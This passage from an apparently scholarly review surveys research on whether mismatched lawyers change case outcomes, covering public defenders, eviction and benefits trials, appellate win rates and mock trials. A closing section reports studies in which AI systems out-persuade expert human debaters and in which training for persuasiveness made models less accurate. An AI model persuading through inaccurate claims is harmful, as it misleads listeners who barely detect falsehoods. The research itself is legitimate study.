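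Anderson and Heaton's data included 89 two-defendant cases in which one defendant had a public defender and the other an appointed lawyer. Courts acquitted 25 of the public defenders' clients of all charges, compared with 16 of the appointed lawyers' clients.

Comparing co-defendants holds constant the police work and the quality of the witnesses, which researchers normally can't observe. But one defendant's lawyer may affect the other's result. If a public defender gets her client a lighter sentence by having him testify against his co-defendant, the co-defendant may get a heavier one. The comparison would then overstate how much she had helped her own client. It would also poorly predict what would happen if both defendants had lawyers as good as she is.

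### Lawyers with the same employer

Public defenders and appointed lawyers differ in money and support as well as skill. Abrams and Yoon come closer to isolating skill by comparing 76 public defenders in one Las Vegas office, using 11,866 felony cases from 2003 to 2005. The office scheduled lawyers for hearing dates months ahead, and the court filled those dates as cases came in, so the office didn't know the defendant or the charge when it chose the lawyer. The study leaves out capital cases and child sex cases, which the office assigned differently.

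The same lawyer normally handled a case from beginning to end, so the researchers could attribute the result to one person. In other offices, a different lawyer may handle each stage. Abrams and Goonetilleke report in *Assembly-Line Public Defense* (2025) that criminal-justice advocates, scholars and the American Bar Association strongly favour keeping one lawyer throughout.

In Las Vegas, clients of a lawyer at the 90th percentile of ability were 14 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than clients of a lawyer at the 10th. Some of that gap may be due to luck. The lawyers had about 156 cases each, and 39 per cent of defendants served time, so chance alone would put about ten points between the 90th and 10th percentiles even if every lawyer were equally good. Abrams and Yoon's tests rule out luck as the whole explanation. Their figures for sentence length are harder to use,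 because they report the gap between the same percentiles as 1.2 months in the article's introduction and 5.8 months in its results.

They also found that a public defender with ten years' experience reduced average time behind bars by 17 per cent compared with one in her first year. The rank of the lawyer's law school made no detectable difference.

In a more recent study, *Attorney Value-Added and Racial Disparities in the Criminal Justice System*, Mikdash, Hoekstra and Oh (2026) came to a different conclusion about experience. They examined 20,895 minor criminal charges in Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin. The county assigned 180 private lawyers from an alphabetical rota. To allow for luck, the researchers moved each lawyer's score towards the average, adjusting most for lawyers with few cases. After this adjustment, a lawyer at the 90th percentile was six percentage points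 more likely to get a charge dismissed than one at the 10th. The average dismissal rate was 53 per cent.

The better lawyers in Travis County were slightly less experienced and less likely to have attended a top-20 law school. Mikdash and colleagues think this reflects which lawyers choose to take court appointments. Perhaps an excellent lawyer with twenty years' experience has enough paying clients to stop taking appointments, while a mediocre one continues. Experience, law school and race together explained only 8 per cent of the variation in quality. If that is typical, a court that tried to create parity by matching lawyers' credentials would leave most of the difference in skill.

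Lawyer quality also mattered more for Black defendants. An improvement of one standard deviation in lawyer quality raised the chance of dismissal by four percentage points for Black defendants and two for White defendants. The extra benefit that Black defendants got from the top tenth of lawyers was concentrated in charges that are hard to prove, such as disorderly conduct, where it was 15 points. On charges with clearer evidence, such as driving with an invalid licence, the benefit did not clearly differ by race. This fits Agmon's view that skilled lawyers matter most in close cases.

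Most of this extra benefit came from dismissals before trial, so it probably reflects how the lawyers dealt with prosecutors. Mikdash and colleagues define quality as the ability to get charges dismissed, because that is best for the client. A dismissal therefore counts as a success whether or not the defendant committed the offence, and they acknowledge that society may want other things from a defence lawyer.

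### The same lawyer with and without a paying client

Defendants who hire their own lawyers usually do better than those with assigned ones. Agan, Freedman and Owens (2017), in *Is Your Lawyer a Lemon?*, used court records from a large jurisdiction in Texas to study why. They compared lawyers' cases for paying clients with the same lawyers' court-assigned cases for poor defendants. The gap in outcomes came mainly from differences between the cases and from lawyers doing worse when assigned than when hired.

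This design only partly substitutes for random assignment. It holds the lawyer's talent constant, but which defendants can pay isn't random. A defendant with money may also have a steady job or a relative who can track down witnesses, and a judge may see him as a better risk for probation. Still, Mikdash and colleagues summarise the later published version as finding that the gap is more likely to come from how hard lawyers work on assigned cases than from bad lawyers taking those cases. If so, giving a poor defendant the same lawyer as a rich one doesn't guarantee parity, because the lawyer may do less for him.

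### Tenants facing eviction

Defendants in the criminal studies had lawyers. In eviction cases, the landlord almost always has one and the tenant usually doesn't, so a randomized trial that gives tenants lawyers can narrow a much wider gap between the two sides.

*The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001) reported the first randomised trial of a legal-aid programme for poor tenants in New York City's Housing Court. The court entered final judgments against 22 per cent of the tenants with lawyers and 51 per cent of those without. Tenants with lawyers had a similar advantage on eviction orders.

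Seron and colleagues describe these effects as "independent of the merits of the case". Random assignment supports a limited version of that claim, since the tenants with lawyers didn't start with better cases on average. But it doesn't show how often the landlord deserved the judgment that a lawyer prevented.

By the same reasoning as in Philadelphia, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 29 per cent, so at least one group had wrong results in more than 14 per cent of its cases. This calculation also depends on the assumption about deserved outcomes. A lawyer might help a tenant find emergency money to pay the arrears, and the tenant would then no longer deserve a judgment against her.

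A small trial can't show how landlords would respond if most tenants had lawyers. In some contest models, the stronger side spends more when the weaker side does, which would undo part of the gain. New York later introduced free lawyers in stages for tenants with incomes up to twice the federal poverty line. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court* estimates the effect of that staged introduction from court records for 2016 to 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession in court or face an eviction warrant, and courts ordered them to pay less money. The city didn't assign lawyers at random, so the estimate depends on whether the tenants who hadn't yet gained lawyers were comparable. Even so, it suggests that landlords' responses did not cancel the benefit in those years.

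### Full help compared with limited help

Two trials in Massachusetts tested whether tenants who already have some legal help gain from a lawyer who handles the whole case. The same three researchers ran both trials and got very different results.

*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports that in the District Court trial, about two-thirds of the tenants offered full representation kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the others. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) reports no statistically significant evidence from the Housing Court trial that the offer of full representation affected possession of the home, the money at stake or the burden on the court.

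The comparison groups help to explain this. According to Greiner and colleagues' slides comparing the trials, staff lawyers in the District Court trial helped almost all tenants with their written answers and with requests for information from the landlord. The programme then made no further offer of a lawyer to tenants who weren't offered full representation. In the Housing Court trial, help with the paperwork was available to all the tenants who had been sued. Full representation had less to add there because the programme also referred the comparison group to a lawyer-for-the-day scheme, which provides a lawyer at the courthouse.

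The Housing Court's active judge and housing specialists may have narrowed the difference further, because they could bring out some of what a tenant's lawyer would otherwise have had to raise. This would fit Fluet and Lanzi's result that a neutral judge can replace two opposed examiners, at least for evidence already available in court.

But the lawyers also behaved differently. The slides describe the District Court lawyers as aggressive and confrontational, and the Housing Court lawyers as deal-brokers. The District Court provider sought out tenants and screened them, so it could choose those a lawyer was most likely to help. The Housing Court provider took people who came to it and did not screen them. Random assignment makes groups comparable only within a trial, so the tenants in one trial may still differ from those in the other.

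The two trials differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered most. Their samples were also small. J-PAL's *The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance in a District Court*, a summary by a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports 129 cases, and J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* reports 184. If the Housing Court groups were equal in size and half the tenants kept their homes, chance could easily produce a difference of up to 14 percentage points between the groups. The Housing Court trial could therefore have missed a moderate benefit, though probably not one as large as in the District Court.

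The District Court result suggests that some legal help may not be enough. Tenants there had a lawyer's help with the paperwork, and full representation still doubled the share who kept their homes. But neither study independently measured which tenants had the right to stay.

### Unemployment benefits

The result that most surprised people who work in legal aid came from appeals over unemployment benefits. *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) describes an experiment that randomly offered claimants representation by the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, where law students handle cases supervised by qualified lawyers. These appeals were actually short new trials before an administrative law judge, an official who decides disputes within a government agency.

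The offer had no statistically significant effect on the chance of winning, and it lengthened the process. Selbin, Charn and colleagues (2012), in *Service Delivery, Resource Allocation, and Access to Justice*, point out that the offer may have harmed clients through this delay. A claimant without wages may suffer while waiting for benefits, even if she eventually wins.

The trial measured the effect of an *offer*, which can be much smaller than the effect of having a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer raises a claimant's chance of winning by 20 points. If 90 per cent of people offered a lawyer use one, and 40 per cent of the others find one elsewhere, the offer raises the win rate by only 10 points. Anderson and Heaton could scale up their result to allow for this, but Greiner and Pattanayak could not measure all the effects of using a lawyer. A legal-aid office may care most about the effect of an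 offer, since it controls only the offer, but the effect of using a lawyer matters more for parity.

The trial could also easily have missed a ten-point effect. It had 207 cases, according to J-PAL's *Legal Assistance for Unemployment Benefit Claims in the United States*. If half the claimants received offers and about two-thirds of all claimants won, chance could easily produce a difference of 13 points in either direction. So the result is good evidence against a very large benefit from the offer, but weak evidence that lawyers make no difference.

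There are also reasons to expect a small effect. J-PAL reports that claimants across Massachusetts won 47 per cent of the appeals they started themselves and 75 per cent of those their employers started. In the employers' appeals, a lawyer could therefore raise the average claimant's chance of winning by at most 25 percentage points. The people in the trial had phoned the clinic to ask for help, and may have been better than most at finding other help or speaking for themselves. Judges may also have left lawyers less to do by asking the important questions themselves in short hearings about why someone lost a job, but the trial didn't compare active judges with passive ones.

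## Court records on who wins when one side is better represented

Few courts assign lawyers at random, so most research on unequal advocates uses ordinary court records. Those records cover many more courts and kinds of dispute than experiments with random assignment do. But strong cases attract good lawyers, and a party that can pick its cases will drop the weak ones, so a high win rate may reflect the cases more than the advocates.

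### Repeat players and one-shotters

Much of this research tests conjectures from *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974), an essay on why richer parties do well in courts that apply the same rules to everyone. A 1996 study ranked it thirteenth among the most-cited law review articles of all time, according to *Why Marc Galanter's "Haves" Article is One of the Most Influential Pieces* (Talesh, 2024).

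Galanter sorts litigants by how often they go to court. A *repeat player*, such as an insurance company or a prosecutor, fights many similar cases, has little at stake in any one of them and can plan for the long run. A *one-shotter*, such as an injured driver or a divorcing spouse, goes to court rarely and may have a great deal to lose. Repeat players are usually richer than one-shotters, but a homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is a repeat player with hardly any of the usual advantages.

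Several of those advantages would remain even if both sides had equally good lawyers. The repeat player writes the contract and keeps the records, so it has prepared its evidence before any dispute begins. It also gets to know the court staff. In one small claims court, a clerk who saw the same creditors' representatives for months tended to be more receptive to their account than to the debtor's, apparently because he knew them and not the debtor.

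A repeat player can also spread its risks. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning £100,000. Her claim is worth £50,000 on average, but she can't risk getting nothing, so she settles for £35,000. An insurer facing 100 such claims doesn't much mind how any one turns out. If all 100 drivers settle, it pays £1.5 million less than it could expect to pay at trial, not counting legal costs, and no judge hears an argument from either side.

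Choosing which cases to fight lets a repeat player influence the law. Galanter takes an example from the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay, who studied American car dealers suing manufacturers under a law that required good faith. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers in a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they didn't. The dealers mostly wanted money, so they accepted the settlements, and the courts were left with cases that suited the manufacturers.

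Accuracy, as defined earlier, doesn't capture this advantage because it measures decisions against existing law. If manufacturers have shaped that law through their choice of cases, a court can decide every later claim correctly and still favour them. Giving the next dealer an excellent lawyer won't undo the earlier rulings. Galanter claims only that repeat players have better opportunities to bring promising cases before judges and keep unpromising ones away, not that litigants' strategies are the main influence on legal rules.

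A specialist lawyer who represents one-shotters is also a repeat player, and can close much of the gap in expertise. But an insurer's lawyer may give up one case to gain an advantage in others, while professional ethics forbids an injury lawyer to sacrifice one client for the next. Galanter also cites research finding that on all but the largest injury claims, a lawyer loses money by preparing a case thoroughly instead of settling early. The parties can therefore be far from equal even when their lawyers are equally able.

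The data available in 1974 fit these conjectures but don't prove them. Craig Wanner analysed 7,900 civil cases in three American cities and found that businesses and government bodies brought almost six in ten. These organisations won more often than individual plaintiffs, and settled and lost less often. They may have done better because repeat players have an unfair edge, or because they mostly sue over clear debts, like the bank in the earlier example.

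### Who wins on appeal

Both sides usually have lawyers on appeal, which makes the comparison fairer. But appellants tend to win most of their appeals in some courts and fewer in others, so raw win rates can mislead. Galanter reports figures for the United States Supreme Court that the political scientist Robert Scigliano collected.

| | Federal government | Parties in general |
|---|---|---|
| Wins when it brings the appeal | About 70% | About 67% |
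| Wins when the other side appeals | 56% | About 33% |

The government appealed only a tenth of the defeats it could have appealed, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. Yet this selectiveness seems to have helped it little, since it did barely better than other appellants. Its large advantage came in cases its opponents appealed. Skilled lawyers are one possible reason. Scigliano also mentions the credibility that government lawyers had built up with the justices, and the justices' agreement with the government about the law. If the justices agreed with the government anyway, better lawyers on the other side might have changed little.

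Later researchers combined these two rates into a *net advantage*, which is a party's success rate when it appeals minus its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. The government's net advantage is 70 − 44, or 26 percentage points. A party with no edge scores about zero whether the court usually upholds lower courts or usually overturns them.

Political scientists and sociologists who used such comparisons found effects of very different sizes. Stanton Wheeler and three colleagues studied sixteen American state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970 and found that stronger parties usually did better than weaker ones, but only slightly. Reginald Sheehan and two colleagues found little sign that resources explained success in the United States Supreme Court once they accounted for the justices' political leanings. Stacia Haynie found that weaker parties did better than stronger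 ones in the Philippine Supreme Court, contrary to the essay's argument. She suggested that the judges were trying to strengthen the court's legitimacy.

These results show that a judge's sympathies can outweigh a difference in resources. They are weaker evidence against the rest of the theory, because a clever repeat player settles the cases it expects to lose, and a case like that of the injured driver who took £35,000 never appears in an appeal court's records. If settlement leaves mostly close cases on appeal, as Agmon expects it to at trial, a party with a large advantage earlier in the dispute may win only slightly more than half of its appeals. This selection of cases could therefore hide a real advantage on appeal as easily as it could create a false one.

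### Comparing the two lawyers

Justice Harry Blackmun graded the lawyers who argued before him in the United States Supreme Court, and his grades measure a lawyer's quality much more directly than the type of party does. Johnson, Wahlbeck and Spriggs (2006) used them to compare opposing lawyers in *The Influence of Oral Arguments on the U.S. Supreme Court*. They found that justices were much more likely to vote for the side whose lawyer he had graded higher, even after allowing for the justices' ideologies.

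However, a strong case can make its lawyer sound better. Suppose the side with the stronger case gets the higher grade 80 per cent of the time and wins 80 per cent of the time, and the lawyer's performance has no effect on the votes. The side with the higher grade would still win 68 per cent of cases. It would win with the stronger case in 64 per cent and with the weaker case in 4 per cent.

Blackmun might also have given higher grades to lawyers he already agreed with. Johnson and colleagues found that lawyers with credentials such as experience before the Court tended to get higher grades, which suggests that he was grading skill at least in part. This finding is better evidence against bias than against the possibility that higher-graded lawyers had stronger cases, since experienced lawyers may attract stronger cases. The study had no independent measure of which side was right in law.

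McAtee and McGuire, in *How Do Legal Arguments Affect the Supreme Court?*, compared the experience of opposing lawyers. Experience helped in cases on obscure subjects but made little difference in prominent ones, where the justices tend to have firm views and know more about the issues. This counts somewhat against the rival explanation that experienced lawyers win only because they attract stronger cases, since they should then have had an advantage in prominent cases too. It also suggests that parity matters less when a judge knows the subject, though judges with firm views may instead be ignoring the arguments.

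John Szmer and two colleagues studied Supreme Court of Canada decisions from 1988 to 2000 and found that lawyers with more experience of the court, and larger teams of lawyers, had more success. They allowed for the type of client, so the result is less likely to merely reflect governments and companies hiring better lawyers. But a client may hire a large team because it thinks the case is important and winnable, and court records don't show that judgement.

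### Having a lawyer at all

The gap is usually much wider in ordinary civil courts, where one side may have no lawyer. Sandefur (2015), in *Elements of Professional Expertise*, combined earlier studies of how lawyers affect civil cases. The Illinois News Bureau reports that there were 17 studies, covering about 18,000 cases from more than four decades. In the bureau's release, Sandefur concludes that the effect of lawyers is "potentially very large", and spectacular compared with when people try to represent themselves.

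The word "potentially" matters because Sandefur used *nonparametric bounding*, which calculates the largest and smallest effects that the records allow. This technique doesn't assume that people with and without lawyers have equally good cases.

Suppose 40 of 100 tenants have lawyers and 28 of them win, while 18 of the other 60 win. The win rates are 70 and 30 per cent, a gap of 40 points. If everyone had a lawyer, between 28 and 88 tenants would win, because we don't know how the 60 would have done with one. If nobody had a lawyer, between 18 and 58 would win. Giving everyone a lawyer instead of no one could therefore do anything from lowering the win rate by 30 points to raising it by 70. If we assume that a lawyer never turns a win into a loss, the increase is between zero and 70 points. Court records alone can show that lawyers might have a very large effect, but researchers need stronger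 assumptions or a randomised trial to narrow the range.

Sandefur also asked why lawyers help. Jotwell, which publishes reviews of legal scholarship, lists the possible reasons as knowledge of legal doctrine, familiarity with procedure, relationships with others in the system, and professional status. Knowing how to take a case through the court mattered more than knowing legal doctrine. Lawyers made a particularly large difference where their presence got the court to follow its own rules. Sandefur told the Illinois News Bureau that when a lawyer arrives, everyone thinks "maybe we should actually use the law while we're making this decision".

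If that is right, it bears on accuracy more directly than a win rate does. A court that ignores the required notice period before an eviction gets the law wrong, and a lawyer who makes it apply the rule corrects an error. The finding also suggests that advocates need to be good enough rather than equally good. Any competent housing lawyer knows which form to file and which deadline the landlord missed, and a brilliant one would add little on those points. The evidence is indirect, though, because Sandefur compared the size of the lawyers' effect across studies and kinds of case that also differ in other ways.

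Taylor Poppe and Rachlinski (2016), in *Do Lawyers Matter?*, reviewed research on a wider set of disputes. People with lawyers did better in cases about housing, government benefits, family matters, employment, small claims, tax, bankruptcy and personal injury. The advantage was unclear in juvenile court, and perhaps in government benefits cases.

Agreement across so many areas of law is weaker evidence than it looks, because in most of the studies the cases with lawyers differed from the cases without them from the start. An injury lawyer who earns a share of the winnings turns away people with poor claims, who then either drop the claim or fight it alone and lose. Adding more studies with the same bias makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. In juvenile court the bias may run the other way, because judges may be more likely to appoint lawyers for children facing serious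 charges, who tend to get harsher results. The evidence that lawyers help is strongest for housing, where the first New York trial used random assignment and found a large benefit.

### What judges notice, and what they do about it

Judges see both lawyers at work, so they can report a mismatch directly instead of inferring it from the result. For *What Judges Think of the Quality of Legal Representation* (2010), Posner and Yoon surveyed American federal and state judges in 2008. Richard Posner was then a federal appeals judge, and Albert Yoon had worked on the Las Vegas study of public defenders. They surveyed 666 trial and appeal judges, according to *Judges on the Quality of Legal Representation* (2010), a blog post about their draft.

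Posner and Yoon report that judges saw significant disparities between the lawyers in 20 to 40 per cent of their criminal cases. Federal judges rated prosecutors about equal to public defenders and considerably better than court-appointed lawyers, which agrees with the results in Philadelphia. The judges often attributed the mismatch to the litigants' resources.

The survey avoids some of the problems with win rates, but a judge may still mistake a strong case for a strong lawyer. As Marshall pointed out in *Strickland*, judges also can't see the evidence that a lawyer failed to look for. The share of mismatched cases could therefore be higher than they think.

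Posner and Yoon also conclude from the survey answers that judges respond to disparities differently from juries, and that the effect on juries may be greater in civil than in criminal cases. The survey cannot show whether judges correct for mismatches that juries miss, because it records judges' opinions of their own conduct. A judge who thinks she has made up for a weak lawyer may have done too little or too much. Researchers would need cases with known right answers to find out.

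Agmon objects that a judge who helps one side abandons the neutral role, but Galanter describes a Detroit court that was already helping landlords. When tenants had no lawyers, the judges ordinarily did not question landlords about their claims or explain the tenants' possible defences, but they often asked tenants for rent receipts. Clerks gave landlords the forms and helped fill them in. If a landlord was late, the tenant had to wait about 45 minutes, until the judge had called all the day's cases. The court made no such allowance for late tenants.

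The researchers who watched this court thought that experience had made it favour landlords. Its judges and clerks knew many landlords personally and repeatedly heard about unpaid rent, but probably never saw the condition of the flats. This familiarity, one of the repeat player's advantages, had affected what the judges thought needed checking. Telling such judges to be more active could make matters worse if they just asked tenants more questions.

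An active judge is a better substitute for parity when a rule specifies what the judge must do, as with the safeguards in *Turner v. Rogers*. A housing court could require its judges to ask every landlord for proof of notice and every tenant about repairs. The Detroit court changed at least one practice more easily, giving tenants a thirty-minute grace period after the observers asked the staff about late arrivals.

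## Laboratory experiments with human judges and unequal persuaders

Court records rarely show whether the better-represented side deserved to win. In a laboratory, researchers can write the case themselves, so they know how strongly the evidence supports each side before the advocates argue. But the advocates are often students, the cases are short, and the verdicts have no real consequences.

### Searching harder for the weaker case

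Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, asked 104 first-year law students to act as lawyers in an invented stabbing case. Two gambling friends, Adams and Zemp, met at a tavern, where Zemp knocked Adams down and threw something towards him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The only issue was whether the stabbing was lawful self-defence.

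The students sat in separate cubicles and had five chances to buy facts about the case with points. They had a reason to stop buying, because each extra fact cost more than the last and they believed their leftover points would affect their pay. They then chose which facts to send to the judge. Half the students were partisans, whose pay depended partly on winning. The others were neutral investigators, whose job was to help the judge decide fairly and accurately. The researchers also set the share of a student's purchased facts that would help that student's side at 25, 50 or 75 per cent.

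Partisans searched harder than neutral investigators only when most of the facts were against them. A partisan with the weaker case, facing another partisan, bought 27.5 facts on average, while one with the stronger case bought 17.0. Every kind of pair sent the judge between 18 and 20 different facts on average, though the mix of facts differed. These results weaken the argument that two partisans search more thoroughly than neutral people do.

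| Who investigated | Facts found (for side A – for side B) | Facts the judge received |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral investigators | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two neutral investigators | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
| A partisan for A and a neutral investigator | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| A partisan for A and a neutral investigator | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
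| A partisan for A and a neutral investigator | 75–25 | 88–12 |

Simple arithmetic comes close to the 36–64 result. Partisans sent the judge very little that hurt their own clients. About seven of the weaker side's 27.5 facts (a quarter) were helpful to it, and about 13 of the stronger side's 17 (three-quarters) were helpful to that side. The weaker side therefore had about seven of the 20 helpful facts, or 35 per cent. The contest formula gives the same answer if the weaker side makes 1.6 times the effort and the stronger side has a merit advantage of 3, because each purchase was three times as likely to help the stronger side. But the contest model predicts that two sides with equal costs and stakes will make equal efforts, and the students on the weaker side made more.

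Two equally matched partisans gave the judge a distorted picture that favoured the weaker case. Lind and colleagues suggest that this could be useful, because if the first facts found are unrepresentative, the side they hurt will keep looking and may correct the impression. That is plausible, but the experiment couldn't show it. The share of helpful facts stayed the same however long a student searched, so the extra searching could only make the picture less accurate.

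The pairing of a partisan with a neutral investigator comes closest to a mismatch between advocates, although the two differed in role rather than in skill or money. The partisan's side gained roughly ten percentage points whatever the facts were. If a judge simply favours the side with more facts, a party with only 45 per cent of them would win after a shift of that size. Two opposed partisans never changed which side was ahead in the cases tested. No judge decided these cases, so the experiment measured the evidence and not the accuracy of verdicts. A judge who knew that only one investigator was partisan might have subtracted the ten points, as Judge Martens expected the Dutch courts to do with the bank manager's testimony.

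Real lawyers may also react differently to a weak case than the students did. Diamond and Zeisel, reviewing Thibaut and Walker's book about these experiments in 1977, pointed out that each student had only one case. An overworked public defender has many, and may respond to bad facts by seeking a plea bargain and spending the time on a more promising client. The weaker side would then search less than the stronger one, which would reverse the distortion. Diamond and Zeisel also objected that the book's versions of adversarial and inquisitorial procedure differed much more than real American and European courts do.

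Another experiment in the book tested Fuller's worry that a judge who hears no advocates will label a case too early. Participants playing judge received 25 facts suggesting that an action was lawful and 25 suggesting that it was unlawful. Half of them had first read a series of cases in which the same kind of action was usually unlawful. This prejudice affected their verdicts less when two opposed advocates presented the facts than when one person presented them all. Diamond and Zeisel suggest that people may listen more critically when they expect bias.

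This result supports Fuller, but only for advocates who have 25 facts each. The experiment didn't show how opposed advocates affect a prejudiced judge when one has 40 facts and the other has 10. Even with equal evidence, the advocate who spoke last had more influence.

### Lawyers and experts in mock trials

Researchers can also show different people the same trial with a better or worse lawyer. Wood (2014) reviewed such work in *Decision-making in Civil Litigation* and found conflicting results. Some researchers found that stronger lawyers get better verdicts, while others found that jurors pay no attention to the difference. The researchers also measured lawyers' strength in different ways, including by law school, years of experience and apparent persuasiveness.

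Wood then showed people a videotaped civil trial, varying the strength of the claimant's evidence and the credibility of both lawyers (how expert and trustworthy they seemed), with props including gaudy ties and flashy watches. When the evidence was strong, a credible claimant's lawyer made a finding of liability more likely if the defence lawyer wasn't credible. When the evidence was ambiguous, the credibility of the claimant's lawyer made a difference if the defence lawyer was credible. A credible claimant's lawyer was also more likely to win at least the full amount requested. The defence lawyer's credibility had a less direct influence, so two equally credible lawyers may not have equal effects.

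In Wood's study, the credibility of the claimant's lawyer affected findings of liability among people who enjoy demanding mental work but not among others, the reverse of what one might expect. Choosing more thoughtful jurors may therefore do little to protect a court from a mismatch between lawyers.

The evidence in Wood's trial either strongly favored the claimant or was ambiguous. A credible lawyer therefore helped claimants win cases they probably deserved to win, or cases with no obvious right answer. This design couldn't test Wertheimer's fear that a good lawyer could win a case the client plainly deserved to lose.

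*Individual versus group decision making* describes a mock-jury experiment in which two experts disagreed and the accurate verdict was defined as the one that fitted the testimony of the expert who relied on a high-quality study. Cross-examination that exposed flaws in the weaker expert's work made jurors more sensitive to the difference between the experts, partly because it made deliberations more productive. Some earlier experiments found no such benefit, possibly because their jurors never deliberated.

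This suggests that a party with the better expert may still need a lawyer who can explain the flaws in the opposing expert's testimony. Otherwise, jurors who hear two experts disagree may distrust both. The result looks more favourable to cross-examination than Fluet and Lanzi's model, but in the model the lawyer tries to make honest testimony look incomplete, while in the experiment the flaws were real. A harder test would have a skilled lawyer cross-examine the better expert and a weak lawyer defend him.

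### AI systems against expert human persuaders

Many of the differences between human persuaders in these experiments are modest. Researchers have been able to study larger differences by using AI systems. An early study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no evidence that a chatbot running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. In an August 2025 experiment, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested was more persuasive than a short human video about immigration. But a video is a weak opponent because the speaker can't answer the viewer's objections.

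Earlier work, including a 2025 experiment with GPT-4 by Salvi and others, had suggested that AI might match or beat online crowd workers at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) therefore compared AI systems with people who were much better at persuasion than crowd workers. Both tried to persuade strangers in live text conversations. The four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners.

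In the experiments on political attitudes, listeners rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten British policy positions. They then had a conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI system that argued for the position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or an AI system. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

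| Persuader | Average shift towards the position, compared with the unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI systems' average.

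Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how well each of their conversations had worked, and could look up what the AI would have said at any moment. They improved by about one point, which could easily be due to chance, and the AI systems still led by 4.1 points.

Limiting the AI worked better than coaching the debaters. The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken about 95 seconds over each, while the AI had produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Levelling down the AI thus closed the gap that remained after coaching had levelled up the debaters. This fits the suggestion from the contest model that when one side can produce arguments much more cheaply, a court has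 to limit output rather than spending.

The gap may be smaller where people can prepare their text in advance, as lawyers can when they reuse earlier writing. To keep out AI-generated messages, the software disabled copying and pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that spoken argument in a courtroom may favour people more than text does, since rapport and personal standing may count for more there.

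The AI's lead was 7.0 points among listeners who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew relatively more. The difference is small, but it is in the same direction as the finding that experienced lawyers gain more in the Supreme Court when the subject is obscure.

In the last experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers recruited from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The average donation was 6.6 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser than after an unrelated chat, and 21.3 pence higher after a conversation with the AI. So the AI could change what people did as well as what they said they believed, at least when little money was at stake.

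Among people who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. This fading matters a great deal in an election campaign, but it offers less protection to a court because courts usually decide soon after hearing the arguments.

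### The number of claims and their accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it supplied. The AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

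The number of claims probably isn't the whole explanation. After coaching, the debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies that they went from about three claims to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was only as persuasive as they were. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive on average, or they must also have been persuading people in some other way.

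Listeners could barely notice falsehoods, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that the truth will win. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims also left listeners feeling as well informed as accurate claims did.

In an earlier set of experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Additional training made the models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also systematically made the models less accurate.

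A model pushed to supply more facts quickly may make more mistakes but persuade through the number of its claims, so falsehoods are not necessarily more persuasive than truths. Still, a developer who trains an AI advocate only to win can't assume that it will be honest as well as skilled. Giving both parties such an advocate would create parity, but the judge would hear more false claims than before. The falsehoods might cancel out if each side exaggerated equally, but they would not supply the facts that a thorough search is meant to find.

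Evidence can still make AI more persuasive. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested AI conversations intended to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The AI was much less effective when told to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument. In that version, 5.7 per cent of the people who initially leaned towards belief came to lean towards disbelief, compared with 16.5 per cent in the standard version.

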